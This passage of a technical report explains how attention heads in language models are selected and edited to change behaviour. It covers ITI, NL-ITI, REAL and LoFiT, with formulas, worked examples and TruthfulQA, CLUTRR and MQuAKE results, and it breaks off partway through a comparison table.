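# Selecting and fine-tuning individual attention heads to change model behavior

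## What an attention head is and what it means to edit one

Attention-head editing changes how a language model behaves by altering a few of its attention heads and leaving the rest of the model alone. Attention heads are internal units that carry information from one position in a text to another, and a model of modest size has about a thousand of them. Researchers have edited heads to make models answer more truthfully and reason more accurately, among other things. Editing is appealing partly because it can involve only a few thousand numbers, while retraining the whole model adjusts billions. It also seems to reveal which parts of a model handle a particular behavior. If changing thirty heads out of a thousand makes a model more truthful, researchers disagree about whether this shows that the model handles truth in those thirty heads. Much of the disagreement concerns where in the computation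 the edit enters.

### Inside a transformer layer

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Most current models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. In Llama 2-7B, an open model from Meta with about seven billion parameters, each vector has 4,096 numbers.

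Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream. They compare it to a communication channel because it does no processing itself and each layer gets the results of earlier layers only through it. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's vector by one more matrix to get the next-token probabilities.

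Each layer has an attention block and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. The MLP block processes each token's vector separately. The attention block brings information from the rest of the text into each token's vector, and it consists of attention heads running in parallel.

Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out the computation for a single head. Take head $h$ at token position $t$. The head multiplies the residual stream at $t$ by a small matrix $W_Q$ to get a query, and multiplies the stream at each position up to $t$ by two others, $W_K$ and $W_V$, to get keys and values. The dot product of the query with a key gives that position a score. A softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and the head output is the weighted average of the values:

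$$z_t^h=\sum_{j\le t} a_{t,j}^h\,W_V^h x_j,\qquad a_{t,j}^h=\mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(W_Q^h x_t)\cdot(W_K^h x_j)}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

Here $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$, and $d_h$ is the length of the head output, 128 in Llama 2-7B. In a sentence such as "Marie lost her keys because she", a head at "she" might put nearly all its weight on "Marie". Its output would then be mostly a compressed copy of some of the information in the residual stream at "Marie".

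The head output is too short to add to a stream of 4,096 numbers. A last matrix, the output projection $W_O$, stretches it to full length. With layer normalization (a rescaling step) left out, the whole layer is:

$$\tilde{x}_t = x_t+\sum_{h=1}^{H} W_O^h\, z_t^h,\qquad x_t^{\text{next}}=\tilde{x}_t+\mathrm{MLP}(\tilde{x}_t)$$

Transformer code usually concatenates the head outputs and multiplies the resulting vector by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is equivalent to splitting the matrix into blocks, one per head, multiplying each head's output by its own block, and adding the results. One can therefore treat a head as a separate unit and edit it without changing the other heads' terms in the sum.

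Most head edits act on $z_t^h$, after attention has gathered its information and before the output projection. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, chose this point for their method, ITI, which shifts the outputs of selected heads while the model generates. Later methods largely kept it. Some papers measure heads after the projection instead. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, use the same layer equation but define a head's contribution as $W_O^h z_t^h$, the full-length vector that is added to the stream. The two vectors differ in length but carry the same information for the rest of the model. In this report, "head output" means $z_t^h$, the shorter vector before projection.

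### Three kinds of edit

The simplest edit adds a fixed vector $v$, the offset, to the head output:

$$z_t^h \leftarrow z_t^h+\alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ is the intervention strength. The offset can be learned through training or computed from averages, for example by subtracting the head's average output on false answers from its average output on truthful ones (the mean-difference direction).

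Adding an offset $\alpha v$ to a head's output $z_t^h$ adds a constant vector to the residual stream, since $W_O^h(z_t^h+\alpha v)=W_O^h z_t^h+\alpha W_O^h v$ and the last term doesn't depend on the text. The head still attends to the same tokens and copies the same information from them. Offsets on several heads in one layer sum to a single constant vector, so a bias term on the output projection would have the same effect. The choice of head determines the layer where the vector is added and the directions it can take, since one head in Llama 2-7B can reach at most 128 of the stream's 4,096 dimensions. The vector's effect on the model's answers still depends on the text, because later layers respond to it nonlinearly. Even so, a successful offset is weaker evidence about what the head normally does than it first appears.

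A scaling vector multiplies the head output element by element:

$$z_t^h \leftarrow s\odot z_t^h$$

Setting every element of $s$ to one changes nothing, and setting every element to zero removes the head from the sum. Unlike an offset, scaling depends on what the head has gathered, because it can only strengthen or weaken what is already in the output, so an element that is zero stays zero.

Training the head's own weight matrices is the most flexible edit and by far the largest. New values in $W_Q$ and $W_K$ change which tokens the head attends to. Neither an offset nor a scaling vector can change the edited head's attention pattern in its own layer. New values in $W_V$ and $W_O$ change what the head copies from the tokens it attends to. *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) lists the query, key, value and output matrices of a 32-layer Llama 2 as 4,096 by 4,096 each.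 One head's share of each matrix is 4,096 by 128, or 524,288 numbers, so the four shares contain 2,097,152 numbers, compared with 128 for an offset.

Many newer models complicate this last kind of edit. Loading keys and values from memory slows down text generation, so *GQA* (Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues, 2023) proposed grouped-query attention. This method divides the query heads into groups and gives each group one shared key head and one shared value head. *HydraHead* (2026) describes it as the most common arrangement in modern large models. Each query head still has its own attention weights, output and block of the output projection, so offsets and scaling vectors work as before. But a change to the shared $W_K$ or $W_V$ affects every head in the group, so training a single head means either leaving those two matrices unchanged or accepting changes to the other heads. Llama 2-7B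 avoids this problem because it has full-sized key and value matrices.

### Where to edit, and what to do there

Every method has to settle which heads to edit and how to edit them. *LOFIT* (Yin, Ye and Durrett, 2024) separates these choices for offsets by describing an intervention as a pair $\langle T,V\rangle$, where $T$ is a set of $K$ heads and $V$ holds one offset for each. A scoring function ranks all the heads in the model, and the top $K$ form $T$. A second procedure then produces the offsets. ITI scores heads by how well a small classifier can detect truthfulness from them, while the paper's own method, LoFiT, learns both the ranking and the offsets from training examples.

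Separating the choice of heads from the choice of edit lets an experimenter vary one while holding the other fixed. For example, an experimenter can train offsets in the same way on the selected heads and on randomly chosen heads. If the random heads do just as well, the selection added nothing, even if the edited model performs well.

*Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* (2024) lists Llama 2-7B as having 32 layers with 32 heads each and a hidden size of 4,096. The model therefore has 1,024 heads, and each head outputs 4,096 / 32 = 128 numbers. Yin and colleagues select 32 heads in some experiments and 96 in others, about 3% and just over 9% of the total (they round the second figure to 10%). Offsets for 32 heads contain 32 × 128 = 4,096 numbers, the same as a single residual stream vector, and offsets for 96 heads contain 12,288.

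Head width varies between models, so editing the same number of heads can change a different number of parameters. Yin and colleagues report the same 12,000 or so parameters for 48 heads in Google's Gemma-7B, which implies about 256 parameters per head. The number of heads to choose from also grows quickly with model size. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) lists 80 layers of 64 heads for Llama-3.1-70B (5,120 heads in total) and 88 layers of 96 heads for Mistral-Large (8,448 in total).

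### Probes, fine-tuning and its cheaper forms

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations to predict a property of the text. In ITI, the probe takes one head's output $z$ and computes $\mathrm{sigmoid}(\theta\cdot z)$, the estimated probability that an answer is true. The probe's accuracy on examples outside its training set measures how well it can predict truth from that head's output. With equal numbers of true and false examples, guessing gives 50% accuracy. High accuracy does not show that the model uses the information, since a head's output can contain information that no later layer uses.

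Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of a particular task. Full fine-tuning updates all the weights. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) trains a small number of parameters and freezes the rest. A method that learns offsets for a few heads is a form of PEFT that trains unusually few parameters.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is the PEFT method most often used as a baseline. It freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains only two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product $BA$ is added to $W$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, the thin matrices have 65,536 parameters in total, while $W$ has almost 16.8 million. After training, $BA$ can be merged into $W$, so the model runs at its original speed.

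ReFT, or representation fine-tuning, edits hidden states instead of weights. *ReFT* (2024) defines an intervention by a function, a layer and a set of token positions. The main version, LoReFT, uses the function

$$\Phi(x)=x+R^{\top}(Wx+b-Rx)$$

in which $R$ has $r$ perpendicular rows of unit length. The rows mark out $r$ directions in the residual stream. The edit removes the stream's current values along those directions and puts in new ones, $Wx+b$, that training has taught it to compute from $x$; everything at right angles to them stays as it was. Unlike an offset, this edit varies with the text. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) treats rank 4 as a competitive setting, and at that rank a single edit in Llama 2-7B takes 32,772 numbers.

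| Edit in Llama 2-7B | Numbers to set |
|---|---|
| Offset on one head | 128 |
| Offsets on 32 heads | 4,096 |
| Offsets on 96 heads | 12,288 |
| One rank-4 LoReFT edit in one layer | 32,772 |
| Rank-8 LoRA on one attention matrix | 65,536 |
| Offsets on all 1,024 heads | 131,072 |
| All four weight matrices of one head | 2,097,152 |

LoRA and ReFT normally act on several matrices or layers at once, so their totals in practice are much higher than the single-edit figures.

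### TruthfulQA and its scores

Much of the evidence about head edits comes from one test, *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021). Its 817 questions invite answers based on common misconceptions and cover 38 categories, such as health, law and conspiracies. When asked "What happens if you crack your knuckles a lot?", OpenAI's GPT-3 answered that you may develop arthritis. Lin, Hilton and Evans tried a first batch of questions on GPT-3, kept the 437 that it did not consistently answer correctly, and then added 380 similar questions without testing them.

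The benchmark's multiple-choice form has two scores. In MC1, each question has a handful of options, only one of them correct, and the model gets the point only if it assigns that option the highest probability as a continuation of the question. In MC2, each question has several true and several false answers, and the score is the share of the total probability that the model assigns to the true ones.

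MC1 and MC2 can change by very different amounts. Suppose a model gives two true answers probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01, and two false ones 0.03 and 0.01. MC2 is 0.03/0.07, or 43%. If MC1 counts only the first true answer, the model scores zero on it. If an edit then raises that answer's probability from 0.02 to 0.031, MC1 rises to 100% on this question, while MC2 rises only to 51%. A large gain in MC1 can therefore come from many small shifts in probability. *New improved multiple choice truthfulqa*, by the benchmark's makers, has since recommended a two-choice version, because test-taking tricks could inflate scores when a model sees all the options together.

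In the generation form, the model writes its own answer, and a judge marks it for truth and informativeness. Lin and colleagues count an answer as truthful if it avoids asserting anything false, so "I have no comment" counts as truthful. A model that gave this reply to all 817 questions would be 100% truthful but almost entirely uninformative. Head-editing papers therefore report True×Info, the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones. The model that always replies "I have no comment" would score 0%, or slightly more if the judge gives credit for declining a question that has no answer. A model that is truthful 60% of the time and informative 90% of the time would score 54%.

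Multiplying the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones overstates the performance of a model whose truthfulness comes largely from declining to answer. Lin and colleagues instead reported the share of answers that were both true and informative, which equals the product only when the two properties are statistically independent. Their best model, GPT-3 with a helpful prompt, was truthful on 58% of questions. Its answers were true and informative on 21% and false but informative on 42%, so 63% were informative. The product is therefore 37%, well above the 21% of answers that a user would want. For the human participant, the two figures are nearly equal, at about 87%.

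The papers also used different judges. Lin and colleagues relied on human markers for their main results and trained a version of GPT-3 to imitate them, which matched human verdicts on truth 90 to 96% of the time. Li and colleagues used automatic judges of this kind for ITI. OpenAI had withdrawn the underlying GPT-3 model by the time Yin and colleagues tested LoFiT, so they used GPT-4 with a written prompt instead. The True×Info figures in the ITI and LoFiT papers are therefore not strictly comparable.

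## Inference-time intervention on probe-selected heads

Li and colleagues developed ITI because LLaMA-7B, Meta's first open seven-billion-parameter model, seemed to contain more information about truth than its answers showed. On TruthfulQA, Li and colleagues found that a probe on the model's activations recognized true and false answers about 40 percentage points more accurately than the model wrote true ones. (Their online announcement gives 83% for the probe and 30% for the model's own answers, which would make the gap 53 points.)

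The two figures come from different tasks, so the gap is hard to interpret. The probe classifies a finished answer as true or false, so guessing would be right about half the time, while the model must write its own answer to a question designed to prompt a mistake. The probe is also trained on TruthfulQA's labels, which the model isn't given. Still, the gap suggested that some heads might carry information about truth that has little influence on the answer, and that shifting their outputs in a "true" direction might increase that influence.

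### From labeled answers to an offset

TruthfulQA has an average of 3.2 true and 4.1 false reference answers per question. Li and colleagues joined each answer to its question to get 5,918 question-answer pairs labeled true or false. They ran LLaMA-7B on every pair and recorded each head's output at the last token, where the head can attend to the whole answer. For each of the model's 1,024 heads, they trained a separate logistic probe on four fifths of the pairs and measured its accuracy on the remaining fifth.

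Many probes did no better than chance. The best one, on the 18th head of the 14th layer, correctly classified 83.3% of the validation pairs. Most of the heads with accurate probes were in the early and middle layers. ITI ranks the heads by their probes' validation accuracy and edits the top $K$. After testing different values of $K$ and the intervention strength, Li and colleagues chose 48 heads and a strength of 15 for their main experiments.

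Each selected head then needs a direction and a distance. For the direction, ITI takes the mean difference and scales it to length one. For the distance, it measures how widely the head's outputs spread along that direction and multiplies this standard deviation, $\sigma$, by $\alpha$:

$$z_t^h \leftarrow z_t^h+\alpha\,\sigma^h\,\theta^h,\qquad \theta^h=\frac{\mu_{\text{true}}^h-\mu_{\text{false}}^h}{\lVert\mu_{\text{true}}^h-\mu_{\text{false}}^h\rVert}$$

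ITI adds this vector at every token the model generates. Li and colleagues also released a Llama 2-7B chat model with the edit written into its bias terms.

Suppose a head outputs two numbers instead of 128. Its average output is (0.6, 0.2) on true answers and (0.2, −0.1) on false ones. The difference is (0.4, 0.3), which has length 0.5, so the unit direction is (0.8, 0.6). With a standard deviation of 0.1 and an $\alpha$ of 15, the shift is (1.2, 0.9). Its length is 1.5, three times the distance between the two averages. The average output on false answers moves from (0.2, −0.1) to (1.4, 0.8), far past the original average for true answers. The average output on true answers moves by the same amount, to (1.8, 1.1).

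The standard deviation of 0.1 keeps the arithmetic simple, but a real head with these averages would have a larger one. Li and colleagues compute $\sigma$ over true and false answers together, so the distance between the averages adds to the spread. With roughly equal numbers of each, $\sigma$ is at least about half that distance, so an $\alpha$ of 15 shifts the output by at least seven times that distance. ITI therefore pushes the head's output well outside its normal range, rather than turning a typical "false" output into a typical "true" one, and it depends on the later layers still producing sensible results.

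LLaMA-7B's scores barely changed when Li and colleagues shifted the selected heads by 20 standard deviations in random directions. They suggest that shifting any one head can't do much damage to the model's fluency or knowledge, but that shifting many heads in well-chosen directions can affect something as broad as truthfulness.

### Results on TruthfulQA

The main results, from 2023, are for LLaMA-7B and for Alpaca and Vicuna, two versions of it that other groups had fine-tuned to follow instructions.

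| Model | True×Info without ITI | True×Info with ITI | Truthful share without ITI | Truthful share with ITI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 30.5% | 43.5% | 31.6% | 49.1% |
| LLaMA-7B, few-shot prompt | 49.5% | 51.4% | 49.5% | 53.5% |
| Alpaca | 32.5% | 65.1% | 32.7% | 66.6% |
| Vicuna | 51.5% | 74.0% | 55.6% | 88.6% |

Few-shot prompting puts solved examples into the prompt. To make the comparison fair, Li and colleagues gave ITI and the prompt the same 5% of TruthfulQA, or about 40 questions. Prompting alone scored 49.5% on True×Info, six points more than ITI alone, and adding ITI to the prompt raised the score by only another two points. Each method alone made LLaMA-7B truthful about equally often, at 49.5% with prompting and 49.1% with ITI. But all of the prompted model's answers were informative, compared with 89% under ITI (True×Info divided by the truthful share).

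Li and colleagues tested Alpaca and Vicuna using two-fold cross-validation. They chose heads and computed directions on half of the questions, tested on the other half, and then swapped the halves. Alpaca's score doubled, and almost none of the gain came from evasion, since about 98% of its answers remained informative. Vicuna's truthfulness rose by 33 points, but it also became more evasive, and its share of informative answers fell from about 93% to 84%.

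On LLaMA-7B, using 5% of the questions, ITI raised True×Info by 13 points but raised multiple-choice accuracy only from 25.7% to 25.9%. The edited model wrote truthful answers more often but was only slightly better at ranking the benchmark's own answers.

Some of the improvements in the published answers are also doubtful. When asked to compare winters in London and New York, the edited model said they are similar. The automatic judge counted this as a change from false to true, although the reference answer is that New York is colder and snowier. Many other changes are clear improvements. For example, before the edit the model said that smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, and afterwards it said that the pieces will break. One reader of Li and colleagues' announcement guessed that the judge had misclassified perhaps 10 to 20% of the answers.

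### Which direction to push

Shifting a head's output along its probe's weight vector raises the probe's estimate that the answer is true faster than any other shift of the same size, so the weight vector is a natural choice for the offset. Li and colleagues compared it with three alternatives on LLaMA-7B, tuning $\alpha$ separately for each. One was contrast-consistent search (CCS), which finds a direction from pairs of opposite answers without labels for which one is true.

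| Direction | Best $\alpha$ | True×Info | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | 30.5% | 0.00 |
| Random | 20 | 31.2% | 0.02 |
| CCS | 5 | 33.4% | 0.06 |
| Probe weights | 15 | 34.8% | 0.06 |
| Mean difference | 20 | 42.3% | 0.27 |

Edits along the mean-difference direction gained almost 12 points, while edits along the probe weights gained only about four. But the KL divergence, which measures how much an edit changes the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary web text, was more than four times as large for the mean difference, so some of its advantage could come from changing the model more. Its score also had a standard deviation of about five points across runs.

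There is a good statistical reason for the two directions to differ. If true and false answers spread around their averages in the same way, with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the best linear classifier has weights

$$w\propto\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_{\text{true}}-\mu_{\text{false}})$$

If the head's two numbers in the earlier example vary independently among true answers and among false answers, with variances of 0.04 and 0.01, then dividing the difference in averages (0.4, 0.3) by the variances gives (10, 30). The classifier therefore puts three times as much weight on the second number, although the averages differ more in the first. This makes sense for classification because the second number is less noisy. But using the same vector as an offset mostly changes the number in which true and false answers differ less.

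*The Geometry of Truth* (2023) describes a related problem in which logistic regression tilts its direction to avoid interference from unrelated features that overlap with truth. To test the consequences, the paper takes directions from true and false statements about cities and adds them to the residual stream of Llama 2 models while they label Spanish-English translations as true or false. On its scale, 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model accepts false statements as confidently as it normally accepts true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the logistic-regression direction scored 0.13 and the mean difference scored 0.77. The mean difference scored higher in seven of eight such comparisons, even though the probes classified the translations about equally well. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the gap was often small (0.55 against 0.58 for the same test).

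In *The Geometry of Truth*, a direction computed only from probable and improbable text, with no truth labels, scored 0.70 in the smaller model. This may be because true translations also tend to be probable text. The result makes the mean difference look less special as a measure of truth, since a shift can evidently make a model label false statements as true through a property that only correlates with truth.

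Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, dealt with the problem of unequal disturbance. They compared directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount. Working in the residual stream of three newer models, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, they built a continuous range of directions:

$$w_\lambda\propto(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_{\text{true}}-\mu_{\text{false}})$$

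A small $\lambda$ gives something close to the classifier above, and a very large one gives the mean difference. On TruthfulQA, the direction that classified answers best shifted the model's preference for the true answer only 21 to 64% as much as the mean difference did, and no direction in the range did clearly better than the mean difference. Li and colleagues' ranking therefore holds for truthfulness when side effects are equal. It doesn't hold in the main experiment on review sentiment, where the best classifier steered about as well as the mean difference.

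### A nonlinear probe and more tokens

*Non-Linear Inference Time Intervention* (NL-ITI; Hoscilowicz, Wiacek and colleagues, 2024) keeps ITI's overall method but changes how it measures the heads. NL-ITI replaces each logistic probe with a small neural network with one hidden layer, which can detect patterns that no single direction captures. NL-ITI also averages a head's output over several tokens at the end of the answer instead of using only the last. The best setting averaged four tokens for the probe and six for the offset.

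They tested it on Llama 2-7B-Chat with few-shot prompting:

| Method | MC1 | MC2 |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 33.54% | 50.34% |
| ITI | 36.35% | 54.72% |
| NL-ITI with a linear probe | 42.96% | 61.48% |
| NL-ITI with the last token only | 40.75% | 59.83% |
| NL-ITI | 50.19% | 67.73% |

NL-ITI beat ITI by almost 14 points on MC1, a relative gain of 38%. (The paper's text gives relative gains of 13% and 16%, which look like differences in percentage points.) On its own, averaging over tokens added 6.6 points to ITI, and the nonlinear probe added 4.4. MC2 also rose by 13 points over ITI, so small probability changes that tip MC1 answers from wrong to right don't fully explain the improvement. But Hoscilowicz and colleagues report only multiple-choice scores, in the format that TruthfulQA's creators have since replaced, and results with ITI show that scores for written answers and multiple choice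 can change quite differently.

Token averaging makes sense because an answer such as "No, that is a myth" may reveal more about its truth in the middle than at the final token. The benefit of the nonlinear probe is harder to explain. It detected truth-related information in many more heads than the linear probes did, and accuracy rose most in the first six layers. The linear probes may have missed some of this information, or the nonlinear probe may have learned regularities in the dataset for itself. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews tests in which probes are trained on arbitrary labels that they can only memorize. Nonlinear probes tend to do well on these tests, so their high accuracy is weaker evidence about the model. Hoscilowicz and colleagues saw signs of the same problem when larger probe networks did worse, which they attributed to overfitting.

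Better probes haven't reliably produced better edits elsewhere. In *Search for Truth from Reasoning* (2026), a more expressive probe raised truth detection from about 78% to 84%, but the edited model, Qwen3-1.7B, did no better on math and coding problems. As in NL-ITI, the probe only helped decide where to edit, and a separate calculation supplied the vectors. In *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026) found that probes with one to three hidden layers did slightly worse than linear ones in their own steering method. They also found that ITI mostly matched or fell short of few-shot prompting on three newer models.

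*REAL* (Zhan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest support for scoring heads differently. For each head, it trains a small network that compresses the head's output into a short sequence of codes, then ranks the heads by how well the codes separate true answers from false ones. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, REAL's top 48 heads hardly overlapped with ITI's. Adding mean-difference offsets to ITI's heads lowered MC1 from 40.2% to 24.5%, while adding the same kind of offset to REAL's heads raised it to 44.4%. In Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, ITI lowered MC1 from 38.6% to 36.7%, and REAL raised it to 42.1%. REAL also intervenes more strongly on higher-ranked heads, but this made almost no difference with 48 heads in Llama 2-7B-Chat (37.0% against 36.9% with equal strengths), so most of the gain probably comes from the choice of heads.

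Zhan and colleagues suspect that grouped-query attention explains ITI's failures on the newer models. Offsets on other heads of the same models worked, so grouped-query attention doesn't prevent offsets from working in general, though it may disrupt the ranking of heads by linear probes. ITI and REAL both choose heads whose outputs distinguish true from false answers, but they choose almost entirely different heads, which complicates any claim about where truth is located.

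### What a probe can and cannot establish about a head

If a probe's validation accuracy is well above the right baseline, the head's output at the end of an answer contains information that predicts the answer's label. Li and colleagues use a baseline of 50% for ITI. This is too low because about 56% of their pairs are false, so a probe that always predicted "false" would score above 50%.

The wording of the answers also gives clues about which ones are true. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, trained a classifier on six surface features of TruthfulQA answers, such as length, hedging and the number of negations. It identified the true answers with 68.9% accuracy without seeing the questions. Negations mattered most, as one would expect in a benchmark about misconceptions, where the truth is often that nothing happens. Namjoo and colleagues used the newer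 two-choice version of TruthfulQA, so the figure doesn't apply exactly to ITI's 5,918 pairs. Even so, a head that responds to negation could score well above 50% without carrying any information about truth. The reader who criticized the automatic judge had a similar worry about the edit itself, that ITI might mainly be giving the model a more careful style.

The ranking is also noisy. Under two-fold cross-validation, the validation set contains about 590 pairs, so the accuracy of a probe that is right 80% of the time has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Heads near the cutoff can swap ranks by chance. And since many heads can carry the same information, a high rank doesn't mean a head is important. When Li and colleagues trained one probe on the outputs of all the heads together, it reached 84.4% accuracy, only 1.1 points more than the best single head.

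High probe accuracy also doesn't show that the model uses the information. In synthetic tests in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), a probe could extract a property with high accuracy even when the model's task didn't require it. ITI gives a further reason for doubt, because the probe is applied to a head's output after a complete answer, while the edit has to influence the model as it writes one. A head might encode that a finished sentence is false without affecting which words the model chooses.

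ITI also scores heads using a probe's direction but edits them along a different one, the mean difference. In the models Sadeghi and Becker tested, the best classifying direction scored a random true answer above a random false one 96 to 98% of the time, while the mean difference did so 60 to 89% of the time. Both ranges include the equivalent test for sentiment. These measurements concern the residual stream, but if heads behave similarly, ITI can select a head for the top 48 because of information that the offset barely changes.

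Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured how far a truth probe and the model rely on the same information. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many learned features, on one layer of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which was instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. Of the 200 features most aligned with the probe, only 22 (11%) were also among the 200 to which the model's answer was most sensitive, though chance would give about two. Removing 16 features that were on both lists flipped 13% of the answers, compared with 6% for 16 features that only the probe favored and 1% for random ones. On held-out statements the gap was narrower, at 12% against 8.5%. A probe is therefore a better guide than chance to what affects the output, but most of the features it weights heavily have little effect.

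The same mismatch appears when researchers use probes to choose whole layers. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) reports that steering emotion in Qwen2.5-Omni at the layer with the most accurate probe worked no better than adding a random direction. Steering several middle-to-late layers had an effect about 26 times as strong, although part of that difference must come from editing more layers.

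Testing whether a model uses a property requires changing its activations and observing the output. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removes the property and measures how much the model's performance on its main task changes. ITI also changes activations, and shows that a large shift in the selected heads' activations can change the answers. But the ranking used to select those heads doesn't measure their effect on the output.

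## LoFiT, which learns where to edit and then what to add

LoFiT ranks heads by training, not with the probes that ITI uses. Yin and colleagues attach a trainable vector to every head, train the vectors on the task, and select the heads whose vectors moved furthest from zero. They then discard these vectors and train an offset on each selected head. The model's original weights stay frozen in both stages.

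### Stage one: rescaling every head

Each head $h$ gets a vector $A^h$ of the same length as its output, and the output becomes

$$z_t^h \leftarrow (1+A^h)\odot z_t^h$$

This is a scaling vector written as a change from one, so $A^h=0$ leaves the head as it was. The elements start as random numbers with a standard deviation of 0.001, which makes the starting point almost identical to the original model. In Llama 2-7B, stage one trains 131,072 numbers to minimize

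$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\lambda\sum_h\lVert A^h\rVert_1$$

The second term, an L1 penalty, adds up the absolute values of all the elements. It pulls every element toward zero with the same force, so an element grows only if its growth keeps reducing the task loss. Yin and colleagues chose a value of $\lambda$ between 0.0005 and 0.005 for each model and task. After training, each head's score is the norm (overall size) of its vector, $\lVert A^h\rVert$, and the $K$ heads with the highest scores are used in stage two.

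Suppose again that a head outputs two numbers, and that training gives it $A^h=(0.3,-0.4)$. An output of (0.6, 0.2) becomes (0.78, 0.12). If the norm is ordinary length, the head's score is 0.5. A head with $A^h=(0.03,0.04)$ scores 0.05, so it ranks lower. The score doesn't depend on the signs of the entries, so a head that training suppresses can rank as high as one that it amplifies.

The gradient of the task loss shows what drives this score:

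$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}}{\partial A^h}=\sum_t z_t^h\odot\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}}{\partial z_t^h}$$

If no later part of the model uses a head's output, the last factor is zero and the task loss gives that head's vector no gradient, however accurate a probe on the head would be. LoFiT's ranking therefore depends on the model's output in a way that ITI's doesn't. Still, it measures how much rescaling a head helps the model fit the training examples, not how much the original model relies on the head. An essential head that already works well might need no rescaling and so get a low score.

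The changes that determine the ranking can be quite small. For CLUTRR, one of the reasoning tasks, Yin and colleagues trained Llama 2-7B on 300 examples for five passes, in batches of eight and with a learning rate of 0.0005. That makes about 190 steps, and their optimizer (AdamW) usually moves a number by no more than about the learning rate at each step, so few elements can have changed by much more than 10%. The learning rate for TruthfulQA was ten times higher.

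### Stage two: training the offsets

Stage two removes the scaling vectors and gives each selected head an offset $v^h$, again starting from random numbers with a standard deviation of 0.001:

$$z_t^h \leftarrow z_t^h+v^h$$

Training sets the offset's length as well as its direction, so users don't have to choose an intervention strength. LoFiT adds the same offset at every token position during training and at every step when the model writes an answer. LoFiT uses the same training examples to select the heads and to learn the offsets.

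For the two reasoning tasks, the loss is cross-entropy on the correct answer $y$ to a prompt $q$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}=-\sum_t\log p(y_t\mid q,y_{<t})$$

For TruthfulQA, Yin and colleagues used direct preference optimization (DPO), because Li and colleagues had found ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers ineffective there. DPO trains on pairs of answers to the same question, here a true one $y^+$ and a false one $y^-$. It rewards the edited model $p$ for raising the true answer's probability relative to the false one's, compared with the original model $p_0$:

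$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p(y^+\mid q)}{p_0(y^+\mid q)}-\log\frac{p(y^-\mid q)}{p_0(y^-\mid q)}\right]\right)$$

LoFiT sets $\beta$ to 0.5. Before training, both ratios are about one and the loss is 0.69. If an edit doubles the probability of the true answer and halves that of the false one, the loss falls to 0.41.

### Two reasoning tasks: CLUTRR and MQuAKE

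*CLUTRR* (2019) tests reasoning about family relationships. A program picks a relationship to ask about from a randomly generated family tree, finds a set of facts that together imply it, and turns those facts into a story using templates and paraphrases written by crowd workers. The story never states the answer. In an example from *Differentiable Reasoning over Long Stories* (2022), Dorothy goes for ice cream with her brother Michael, who is Donald's father. The model has to work out that Dorothy is Donald's aunt.

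Yin and colleagues used only questions that, like this one, combine two facts. They used 300 for training, 450 for validation and 450 for testing. In early trials, the models sometimes refused to answer because the names matched real people with different relationships, so the researchers instructed the model in the final prompt to assume that the story is true.

*MQuAKE* (2023) was built to test knowledge editing, in which researchers change a fact stored in a model. Its questions have answers that depend only indirectly on the changed fact. One entry, described in *Knowledge Graph Enhanced Large Language Model Editing* (2024), changes two facts, so that the singer Betty Carter plays instrumental rock and the head of state of the USA is Norodom Sihamoni. The question is who the head of state is in the country where Betty Carter's genre originated. A model that has incorporated both changes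 should answer "Norodom Sihamoni".

Yin and colleagues' version puts the new fact in the prompt after the words "Imagine that", so the model only has to reason from a stated false premise. They again kept the two-step questions, which were much easier than longer ones for the editing methods tested in *MQuAKE*. They used 134 examples for training, 95 for validation and 864 for testing.

TruthfulQA has 326 questions for training, 82 for validation and 407 for testing, with two-fold cross-validation. All three training sets are small, like those that methods such as ITI use.

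### Comparison with ITI and RepE

Yin and colleagues compared LoFiT with zero-shot prompting (the unedited model, with no solved examples), ITI and representation engineering (RepE). RepE computes the difference between a model's activations on two contrasting prompts and adds it to the hidden states of a whole layer. In this comparison, it edited only the single best layer. ITI and LoFiT each edited about 3% of the heads (16 in Gemma-7B, 32 in Llama 2-7B and 48 in Llama 2-13B). On CLUTRR and MQuAKE, an answer counts as correct only if it exactly matches the expected one.

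| Method | MC1, Llama 2-7B | MC2, Llama 2-7B | MQuAKE, Llama 2-7B | CLUTRR, Llama 2-7B | Average, Llama 2-7B | Average, Gemma-7B | Average, Llama 2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 28.4% | 43.4% | 18.9% | 64.7% | 38.8% | 40.8% | 40.9% |
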